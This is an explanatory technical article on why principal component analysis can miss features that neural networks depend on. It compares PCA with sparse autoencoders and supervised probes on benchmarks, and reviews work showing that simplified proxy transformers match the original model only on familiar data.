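A plot of the first two principal components shows two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. Each cluster mixes inputs with different values of the hard feature. An analyst who had only this plot would probably conclude that the network copies one input and does little else.

The hard feature appears on the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the same hard feature and two easy ones, the hard feature moved to the fourth component. It was on the fifth with three easy features and on the sixth with four. They expect that in a model with hundreds of features, easy ones could keep some complex but important features out of any ordinary plot. The non-linear method t-SNE showed the hard feature more clearly than PCA when there were few easy features, but its results were also hard to read when there were four.

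Removing components has a similar effect on the network's answers. With only the first two components kept, the network's easy answer was still perfect, but its hard answer was no better than guessing. The hard answer stayed at chance until at least four components were kept, one more than the plots would suggest, possibly because the two results come from different trained networks. When components were removed starting with the first, the easy answer got worse before the hard one.

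### The effect of learning order

The shares are unequal partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Even before training, a linear classifier could read this feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

To separate the effect of learning order from that of difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until the networks had mastered it, then added the easy one. The hard feature began with more variance, but the easy one soon overtook it. The final gap in variance was smaller than when both features were trained simultaneously, so learning order explains part of the gap.

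### Two ways to compute XOR

The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways, which leave different intermediate results in the activations. For example, if X and Y are each 0 or 1, their XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One network might compute it by subtracting the output of a unit for "X and Y" from that of a unit for "X or Y". Another might add the outputs of a unit for "X without Y" and a unit for "Y without X".

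| X | Y | XOR | Units for OR and AND | Units for "only X" and "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same activations, and the second gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same activations. Each network loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no formula can convert either set of activations into the other. By contrast, all the natural representations of a linear feature are linear transformations of one another.

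The table also shows how the variance becomes diluted. If the four inputs are equally common, each unit has variance 3/16 and the total is 6/16. In both networks, XOR explains 2/16 of this, a third of the total, and PCA puts it on the second component. The first component is X + Y in one network and X − Y in the other, and neither network's answer depends on it.

Lampinen and colleagues accounted for this dilution by measuring the variance explained by every possible pattern of the hard feature's inputs (16 patterns for four inputs). This captures all intermediate results that depend only on those inputs. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard inputs explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. The two causes together explain most of the difference, but an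 analyst would need to know in advance which inputs the hard feature uses to repeat this calculation.

### Prevalence, position and exceptions

How often a feature occurs also affects how much variance it explains. The researchers trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair present in half of the examples and the other in a tenth. The rarer feature explained less variance, although the networks computed all four perfectly. The researchers point out that a rare feature has less influence on each round of training, so the network learns it later. But part of the effect is arithmetic. A yes/no feature present in a fraction p of cases has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a half and 0.09 for a tenth. Even if both features shifted the activations by the same amount, the rare one would explain only 36% as much variance.

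To test the effect of position, the researchers used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Given a string of letters, these output the answers to eight questions about its features, one after another. In the part of the network just before the output, features output earlier generally explained more variance than those output later. Position made little difference in the part that processes the input.

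The preference for easy features has exceptions. In small networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and certain common training algorithms, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one, although it moved ahead only late in training. When image networks had to report an object's colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly, but residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, did so for shape, the hardest. Adding two irrelevant objects to each picture reversed this. An analyst therefore can't correct a PCA plot by assuming that the hidden features are always the hardest ones.

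*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) applies the same reasoning to multilingual models, which sometimes fail to recall in one language a fact they learned in another. It proposes that when a text's language is easy to recognise and useful for prediction, the model learns to identify the language early, and this feature dominates the activations and keeps the languages separate.

### Comparing two networks

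Researchers often use representational similarity analysis to compare two networks. They measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlate the two lists of distances. Suppose flipping the easy feature in a two-task network changes the squared distance by 10 and flipping the hard one changes it by 1, about the ratio in the first experiment. If the activations contained nothing else, the network's squared distances would have a correlation of 0.995 with those of a network that computes only the easy feature, and 0.10 with those of one that computes only the hard feature.

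The real networks showed the same pattern. Those trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained on the easy task alone, and very different from those trained on the hard task alone. Networks trained on the same hard task weren't particularly similar to each other, which would be expected if they computed it in different ways. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled one another. Similar activations are therefore poor evidence that two models compute the same thing.

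Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could affect comparisons between language models and brains, which might look alike mainly because the simplest features dominate both. A later result doesn't fit the simplest version of this idea. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, used language models' activations to predict brain recordings of people listening to speech. They needed only 1–3% of the models' dimensions to predict the recordings as well as they could with all of them, but substantially more when those dimensions were the leading principal components. The directions shared with the brain were therefore mostly not those with the greatest variance.

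### Evidence from larger models

The controlled experiments used small networks and artificial data. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) examined 10,000 features of a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet. It rated a feature as simple if a linear classifier could read it from early layers. Simple features, such as detectors for grass or sky colours, appeared earlier in training than complex ones, such as ears, which supports the idea that learning order plays a role. But the complex features also tended to matter less to the classifier's decisions, whereas Lampinen and colleagues had to design their experiments so that both kinds mattered equally. The study therefore can't show that PCA hides complex features that matter as much as simple ones.

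Language models give more direct examples of PCA finding a prominent feature instead of the one an analyst wants. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) describes an experiment that used PCA and k-means to read a review's sentiment from a model's activations. Both methods worked well on ordinary prompts. When the researchers added either "banana" or "shed" at random to each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, because both methods sorted the reviews by the added word.

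*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial distractions with Llama 3.1 8B. One dataset contained political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. PCA was one of several methods tested. Most of them picked up political leaning even with a prompt about correctness, and none was reliable across all the tests. The political labels were not necessarily simpler to compute, so these results concern a feature's prominence, which may not come from simplicity.

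How prominent a feature is in a language model's activations may also have little to do with how much the model depends on it. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* compares the final layers of six models. The last column of the table gives the share of the layer's dimensions needed to keep perplexity within 5% of the intact model's.

| Model | Dimensions | Components holding 90% of variance | Share of dimensions needed |
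|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 2 | 83% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1 | 75% |
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 309 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 335 | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 456 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 723 | 71% |

All six models need most of their dimensions, however concentrated the variance is. In a sample passage, removing the variation along GPT-2's two leading directions did not visibly harm its predictions, but in the small networks the leading components carried the easy feature, and removing them destroyed an answer. Some of the variance in language models must therefore have another source. One candidate is "massive activations", a few units with extremely large values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in Pythia-160M the first component explains more than 90% of the variance from layer 3 to layer 7, and the second explains less than 1%. An analyst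 who followed the usual rule of keeping 70% or 90% of the variance would keep only the first component.

Keeping only the leading components damages GPT-2's predictions, as Salfati also found. In the sample passage, keeping 32 components mostly damaged predictions of content words, while predictions of common function words survived. This resembles the effect of prevalence in the small networks, though function words may also be easier to predict. The problem is less severe in some models. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen, the leading components preserved predictions about as well as directions chosen for their effect on the output, although one direction held over 90% of the variance in a middle layer of each Qwen model.

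Work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 links a small share of variance to a complex ability. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that word later. Only a few of these directions are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split each item's representation into a part built from these directions, with about 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They scaled both parts to equal strength and used each to swap in a different item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they used the small part, and in 5% when they used the remainder.

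Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted the most active of these directions throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. The researchers chose the directions by their effect on the output, not with PCA, so the experiment doesn't show where PCA would have placed them.

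### Computing on encrypted data

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how far activations and computation could come apart in principle. This is a kind of encryption that lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In a simple version, published by van Dijk and colleagues in 2010, the owner of the data chooses a secret odd number p and encrypts a bit m as

c = pq + 2r + m,

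where q is a large random number and r a small one. To decrypt, the owner divides c by p and checks whether the remainder is odd (m = 1) or even (m = 0).

With p = 101, the owner might encrypt one 1 as 714 (7 × 101 + 7) and another as 1,217 (12 × 101 + 5). A computer that doesn't know p can still add them to get 1,931. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so the sum decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 868,938, leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so it decrypts to 1, the AND of the two bits. These two operations and the constant 1 are enough to build any yes/no function. The random part grows with each step, and complete schemes include a way to shrink it.

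Almost all the variance in such encrypted numbers comes from q, which is unrelated to the data, so PCA would find no trace of the bits, even though every step of the calculation depends on them. A system can therefore compute a feature reliably without representing it in a form that PCA or linear regression could detect. This argument is only about what is possible, and nobody suggests that ordinary training produces encryption. The paper notes that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason brains and trained networks have more readable representations.

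### Is "bias" the right word?

One could object that a network which gives more variance to the easy feature isn't biased, because the hard feature takes more steps to compute and its intermediate results have to appear somewhere. The differences in variance also have real effects, since a smaller disturbance is enough to flip the hard answer. Lampinen and colleagues also trained new classifiers to predict a label from a network's activations. When both features predicted the label equally well and were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

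The 2025 paper grants that this objection has some merit, but argues that the differences, whatever one calls them, bias the conclusions analysts draw from methods such as PCA. The experiment with learning order supports this argument. Training on the hard feature first changed the shares of variance but not the network's answers, so the shares can't measure what the network computes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) makes the more general point that rescaling the activations along one direction changes their variance but not the network's behaviour, provided the next layer's weights change to match. This is similar to changing a feature's units. It is therefore fair to call reading variance as importance a bias, but more doubtful that the network itself is biased.

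Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight would mostly add noise, because the first network's two answers depend on only two directions in its 64-dimensional last layer. Steering experiments are stronger evidence, but analysts usually use PCA, clustering or regression to choose what to steer, so they may never test a feature that those methods missed. A strong push along one direction can also mask the effect of another. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a complete description of the system's behaviour. In the two-answer network, an analyst who did this would soon notice that the leading components explain only one of the answers.

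## PCA compared with sparse autoencoders and supervised methods

Researchers have applied PCA to the internal states of neural networks for decades. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who used it in 1991 to follow the state of a small network as it read a sentence word by word. Because PCA can miss features that a network depends on but that account for little variance, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders. Others use labelled examples to train a detector for one concept at a time.

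### How a sparse autoencoder differs from PCA

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction **d**ⱼ with a coefficient zⱼ that is zero or positive. The first half of the network computes the coefficients from the activations **x**, and the second half adds up the entries:

**x̂** = **μ** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ,

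where **μ** is the average activation. Training brings **x̂** as close to **x** as possible while keeping most coefficients at zero, for example by allowing only the 64 largest for each token (a word or part of a word). A layer with 4,096 activations might get a dictionary of 16,384 entries. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry and give it a label, such as "baseball".

PCA also represents **x** as the average plus a weighted sum of directions. Its directions are at right angles to each other, ranked by variance, and no more numerous than the dimensions of **x**, and most inputs have a nonzero weight on every direction. An SAE's directions can be at any angle to each other. SAEs are based on the assumption that the network has many possible features and that each input contains only a few of them.

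Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents three concepts, one per input, as arrows of equal length 120 degrees apart. If the concepts are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary, and keeping one component loses half the variance. An SAE with three entries, one active at a time, can reproduce every input exactly. Researchers call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

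The SAE's assumption fits some properties poorly. For instance, every response has a position on the Assistant Axis that one signed number can describe, but an SAE may spread this scale over several entries.

### Rebuilding activations from 64 numbers

In November 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared how well PCA and sparse autoencoders reconstruct the middle-layer activations of nine language models. The comparison excluded the first principal component because including it would have hidden almost every difference.

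That component mostly reflects massive activations, which occur on a few tokens, often the first in a text. They attract attention (the mechanism by which a model draws information from other tokens) to those tokens. PCA uses squared distances, so a few very large values can determine the first component. If 100 units each have variance 1 across 100 tokens, and one unit then jumps to 1,000 on a single token, that unit's variance rises to about 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, which is 99% of the total. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first position in each text reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

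The table shows the share of the remaining variance that each method left unexplained. Fixed PCA uses the next 64 components for every token, while adaptive PCA chooses the 64 components with the largest values for each token.

| Model | First component's share of variance | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-70M | 82% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
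| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 |

If the measurement had included the first component, the three methods would have left roughly 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.8% of Llama's variance unexplained, and all would have looked excellent.

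Adaptive PCA is the fairer comparison because, like an SAE, it chooses different entries for each token. Choosing per token accounts for 23% to 57% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE, depending on the model. The rest comes from the SAE's dictionary, which is four times as large as the set of components and trained for sparse use. The comparison slightly favours PCA because the SAE had to use some of its 64 coefficients to reconstruct the first component.

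*Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a similar gap in the weights that turn a model's final activations into scores for each word. A single set of 256 principal components, fitted across many stages of training, explained 41% of the variance in Pythia-160M and 23% in Pythia-1B. Sparse dictionaries explained 92% and 86%, though the methods did not have equal budgets. In the earliest stages of OLMo-2-7B's training, PCA with 1,024 components did better than the dictionary.

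### Why a better reconstruction may not be a better explanation

Reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, much as k-means error falls as centres are added. Doubling GPT-2's dictionary reduced the unexplained share from 0.149 to 0.131. A dictionary with one entry for every input would reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining any of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also cites SAEBench, a set of tests in which better reconstruction for a given number of active entries did not reliably improve concept detection or make entries easier to interpret.

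An experiment with verbs shows the problem more directly. The researchers ranked dictionary entries by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. They picked five of the top 50, copied those entries' values from a sentence with a different subject, and checked whether the model switched between "is" and "are". Pythia-1.4B never switched. When the researchers first excluded entries that partly pointed along the first principal component, it switched 32% of the time, although the dictionary and its reconstruction error were the same.

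### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether methods can find a particular concept, which reconstruction tests don't measure. It covered 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, using 72 passages that contained each concept and 72 that did not. Each method had to detect the concept in new passages, some of which used related words in a different sense, and then steer the model into writing about it.

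The PCA method took the activations from the passages with the concept, subtracted their mean, and used the first component. A variant called LAT applied PCA to differences between random pairs of activations. The supervised methods included the difference of means, which was also used for the Assistant Axis. A linear probe learns a weighted sum that separates passages with the concept from those without it, and ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights.

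Detection scores are AUC values (0.5 is chance). For steering, a judge model rated how well each answer included the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is low if any one rating is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
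| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE entry chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Wu and colleagues call PCA's detection score impressive for an unsupervised method, but they ran it on passages selected for containing the concept. PCA is weak here because it subtracts the mean of those passages, which removes what they have in common, including the concept, and leaves their differences. Using all the passages made no significant difference, presumably because topic and style still varied more than the concept did. Massive activations may also have contributed, because if the data contained them, PCA would have returned much the same direction for every concept.

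The low SAE detection score has a different cause, which is that suitable dictionary entries often had poor automatic labels. Using the labelled examples instead of these labels to choose an entry raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered slightly worse than PCA, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer well. Counting words, which uses no activations, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods, so the detection test is weak evidence about what the model represents.

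Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs. They matched dictionary entries to user tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each entry. On several forums, these entries steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. Part of the gain comes from the choice of concepts, since prompting also scored higher on these simpler labels. The result shows that an SAE contains some good steering directions, but it doesn't show that an SAE has one for every concept an analyst might name.

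### Locating a step in a calculation

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate result. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. The researchers take the features thought to hold the carry and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If these features do hold the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted answer.

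Distributed alignment search (DAS), the supervised baseline, uses training examples to learn new directions for each intermediate result. Three other methods use the same kind of examples only to choose among existing coordinates (single neurons, principal components or SAE entries). The simplest baseline swaps the whole list of activations. The table gives averages across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

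| Task | Intermediate result | DAS | Neurons | PCA | SAE | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | position of the right answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| School science questions | letter of the right answer | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Questions about colours | position of the right answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Questions about colours | letter of the right answer | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
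| Addition | carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| Facts about cities | continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |

Across all models and tasks, Mueller and colleagues report 16 direct comparisons between principal components and SAE entries. PCA was ahead in five, including all four on the science questions, where it led by 8 to 17 points. SAEs were ahead in ten, usually by 1 to 3 points but by up to 16 on the colour questions. In their discussion, Mueller and colleagues rank SAE entries below principal components on everything except the colour questions, but in their own results PCA averaged slightly lower than SAEs on the city facts.

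The researchers suspect that the components were poor because the colour task had only about 100 examples. A hundred data points can determine at most 99 components, while a layer of Llama has 4,096 dimensions. The SAEs didn't have this problem because their developers had already trained them on large amounts of text.

PCA looks much better in this benchmark than in AxBench because the benchmark used labelled examples to select any useful components, while AxBench used only the component with the most variance. With enough data, the full set of components is a rotation of the activations, so it loses no information. Even so, neither PCA nor the SAEs generally improved on single neurons, which need no preparation.

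None of the methods located the carry convincingly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may represent it non-linearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear transformations in training achieved substantial gains.

### One component, two dictionary entries

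A study of a neutrino model gives a small example of how the two descriptions can differ. The model estimates where a neutrino came from, using data from IceCube, a telescope whose light sensors are buried in the Antarctic ice. Some of the recorded pulses carry an "auxiliary" flag, which marks signals more likely to be noise. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 entries on the 256 activations that summarise each event.

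One entry responded to bright events with few auxiliary pulses, and another responded to dim events dominated by these pulses. In PCA, both properties appeared on the tenth component. An analyst who kept only the first few components would have missed that component.

The SAE's separation is easier to interpret, but not clearly more accurate. Few and many auxiliary pulses are opposite ends of one scale, which a single principal component can represent with positive and negative values. An SAE needs at least two entries to do this because its coefficients cannot be negative. The researchers describe a continuous axis of quality and brightness spread across many entries. In four training runs with different random seeds, the entry for bright, clean events passed their checks three times, and the entry for auxiliary activity passed only once.

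Neither description showed what the network used. Removing the bright-event entry changed the average error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated entries. A second output, trained to predict the size of that error, did depend on the bright-event entry.

### Where PCA is enough

PCA needs no training, and the same data always give the same components, apart from their signs and any exact ties in variance. SAEs take far more computing, and their results depend on the random starting point. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, only about 47% of the dictionary entries learned for GPT-2 had a close match in a run with a different random start. Among the 50 entries whose removal did the most damage, about 3 had a close match.

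PCA is therefore a sensible first choice for checking whether one direction dominates a layer and which inputs are responsible. It also works for a small set of averages chosen to differ mainly in one respect, such as the role vectors behind the Assistant Axis, and for compressing activations before using labelled examples to select the useful components. When the analyst can already name a concept and give examples of it, the difference of means takes as little computation as PCA and is much more accurate. An SAE is worth the extra computation when the analyst is looking for many rarely active features and has no list of them.

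PCA and SAEs also work well together. Much of the instability in the most important SAE entries came from the first principal component, which an SAE can build from many different combinations of entries. Removing that component before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 entries that recurred in another run from 5.5% to 73%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share rose from 6% to 99.5%, and the unexplained share of the remaining variance fell from 0.32 to 0.21.

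## Simplified transformers that match the original only on familiar data

An analyst who describes a model with a few components or clusters usually checks the description on inputs like those that produced it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether such descriptions also hold on other inputs. They replaced one part of a trained network with a simplified version and compared this proxy model with the original. Salfati's language models with linear blocks were also proxies. A proxy makes a claim such as "four directions capture how this layer works" testable, because if the claim is true, a proxy restricted to those directions should behave like the original on any input.

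### Queries, keys and three ways to simplify them

The networks were transformers, whose attention layers pass information between positions in a text. Each layer contains one or more attention heads. For every position, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies that position's query entry by entry with the key of each position up to i and adds up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights:

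wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ).

The head multiplies each value by its weight and outputs the sum. For example, if the query is (1, 1) and the two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The output comes mostly from the value at the first position. The full set of weights is called the attention pattern.

The first proxy used the singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA. It takes a table X with one key or query per row and writes it as a product:

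X = UΣVᵀ.

The columns of V, called singular vectors, are directions at right angles to each other. The entries of the diagonal matrix Σ rank them by how much of the data lies along each. Multiplying out gives XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ. If the analyst first subtracts each column's mean, XᵀX is a multiple of the covariance matrix, so the singular vectors are the principal components. Otherwise, the first singular vector may partly reflect the mean. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences, computed the singular vectors, and projected every key and query onto the first few before the network calculated its attention weights.

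The second proxy replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre, after k-means was run on the keys and queries separately. The third proxy needed no data. It used one-hot attention, which gives all the attention to the position with the highest score.

### A language made of brackets

The main test used an artificial language of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The depth at any position is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed.

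| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | [ | { | } | ] |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After position 5 the depth is 1. The most recent opening bracket at depth 1 is the round one at position 1, so the next closing bracket must be round. In 2021, Yao and colleagues designed a transformer by hand to use this rule. Its first layer computes the depth at each position, and its second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth.

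Friedman and colleagues trained three two-layer transformers on 200,000 sentences. Each transformer had one attention head per layer, with 32 numbers in each key and query. The networks seemed to learn much the same method. In the first layer, attention spread over the whole sentence, and opening and closing brackets had values with opposite signs. In the second layer, keys and queries lined up by depth along the leading singular vectors. From plots of these patterns, an analyst could reasonably conclude that the network matches brackets by depth. The researchers used the proxies to test how much of the second layer's behaviour this simplified picture captures.

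Each test set had 20,000 sentences. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least 10 positions after the opening brackets they match. A sentence's structure is its order of opening and closing brackets, regardless of type, so `([])[]` and `{()}()` have the same structure.

| Test sentences | What is new | Original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | only the types of bracket | 100% |
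| New structures, up to 32 symbols | the order of opening and closing | near 100% |
| New structures, over 32 symbols | the same, in longer sentences | near 100% |
| Deeper nesting | depths up to 20 | about 75% |

### Measuring fidelity

The simpler of the two fidelity measures is the share of cases in which the proxy and the original predict the same bracket, right or wrong. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the attention patterns P and Q of the two models through their average M:

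JSD = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two attention patterns, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if no position receives attention in both. For example, it is 0.53 for the patterns (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

Measures of this kind can rank simplifications differently. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined circuits, small parts of a network that supposedly perform a task. The usual test replaces the signals outside the circuit and measures how much the output probabilities change. Across four tasks on pretrained language models, in 13.2% to 24.4% of circuit pairs, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well. The percentage depended on how the researchers found the circuits.

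Part of the problem was that the replacements gave the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected ranking errors disappeared. Salfati's linear blocks also gave later blocks unusual inputs. In the bracket experiments, the researchers limited this problem by simplifying only the second attention layer.

### What four dimensions kept and lost

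A proxy with only four of the 32 dimensions agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar structures. On new structures, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the proxy often gave a different answer. Agreement also fell when nesting was deeper, and the k-means proxies showed the same pattern. An analyst who studied only the proxies would therefore have underestimated how well the network handles new sentences.

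The reduction kept coarse information, including the difference between odd and even depths, which one of the leading singular vectors separated. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so a bracket and its possible partners must all be at odd depths or all at even depths. In the example above, a proxy that kept only this distinction could rule out the square bracket at depth 2 but could not tell the round bracket at depth 1 from the curly one at depth 3.

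The errors fit this account. On short sentences with new structures, the proxies generally attended most to a position an even number of places before the one the original attended to most. On the deeper sentences, the original also made mistakes, and at shallower depths these often involved brackets two levels too high or too low. An eight-dimensional proxy made similar mistakes there, so it helps explain some of the original's errors. But at depths 11 and 12 it failed in cases the original got right.

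Clustering is also limited because all the k-means centres came from sentences with a maximum depth of 10. No centre represents depth 15, so the proxy must replace a key from that depth with one that belongs to shallower brackets.

### A proxy that did better than the original

One-hot attention matched the original well on every test set except deeper nesting. On deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate, especially at the greatest depths. In many of these cases the original gave the correct bracket the largest weight but spread too much attention over others. For example, if the original gives 0.4 to the correct round bracket and 0.3 to each of two square ones, the square brackets have a combined weight of 0.6, so the network may predict a square bracket. One-hot attention keeps only the round one.

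The proxy is still unfaithful, since an analyst who trusted the proxy would expect the network to handle deep nesting better than it does. The result also shows that a simplification can diverge from the original on new inputs even if nobody fitted it to familiar data.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a similar reversal for a network that predicts California house prices. The researchers trained the network on areas in the middle 80% of incomes, then trained a linear model to imitate it. The linear model's typical error was larger than the network's by 0.199 on middle incomes and 0.128 on the lowest tenth, but smaller by 0.086 on the highest tenth.

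### Code completion

To try a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions. Each transformer had four layers, with four attention heads per layer and 64 numbers in every key and query. The researchers simplified one head at a time with SVD and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters the original model had predicted correctly.

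Agreement between the simplified and original models was consistently higher on new Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005, though the test compared only three trained models). There was no discernible gap for Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data. The researchers suggest that in real code the surrounding text often reveals which bracket comes next, so a small error in attention does less harm than in the artificial language.

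The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head by keeping 16 of the 64 dimensions reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the unseen languages.

This head seems to be an induction head, which helps the model copy earlier text. If a function contains the name `customerTotal` and the model has just written `customerT`, an induction head attends to the "o" that followed those characters earlier. Copying requires attending to exactly the right position, and the dimensions that SVD discarded apparently helped the head do this, especially in unfamiliar languages.

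### Explaining the gap

One possible cause is the data used to fit the simplification. Suppose all the familiar keys in a two-dimensional head lie along the first axis. SVD with one component keeps only that axis, which loses nothing on familiar inputs. If new inputs produce the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the earlier example, projection turns both into (1, 0), and the attention weights change from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.5 each. Friedman and colleagues expect that including deeper sentences in the clustering data would have improved that proxy.

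They compare this with research on the retina. Some of its neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so researchers could never have learned what those neurons do from experiments with simple bars and grids.

The fitting data cannot explain all the results, however, because many of the "new" sentences were ordinary. Five pairs of brackets can form only 42 structures, but 15 pairs can form almost 9.7 million with no limit on depth. A long sentence drawn in the same way as the training data will therefore almost always have a structure the network has never seen. As a check, the researchers drew a set of long sentences in this way, and the results were nearly identical to those for long sentences with new structures.

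The singular vectors came from training sentences of this ordinary kind, so the proxy can't be failing on long new structures because the data is unfamiliar. More likely, some features the network needs have too little variance to appear among the leading components, as in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues.

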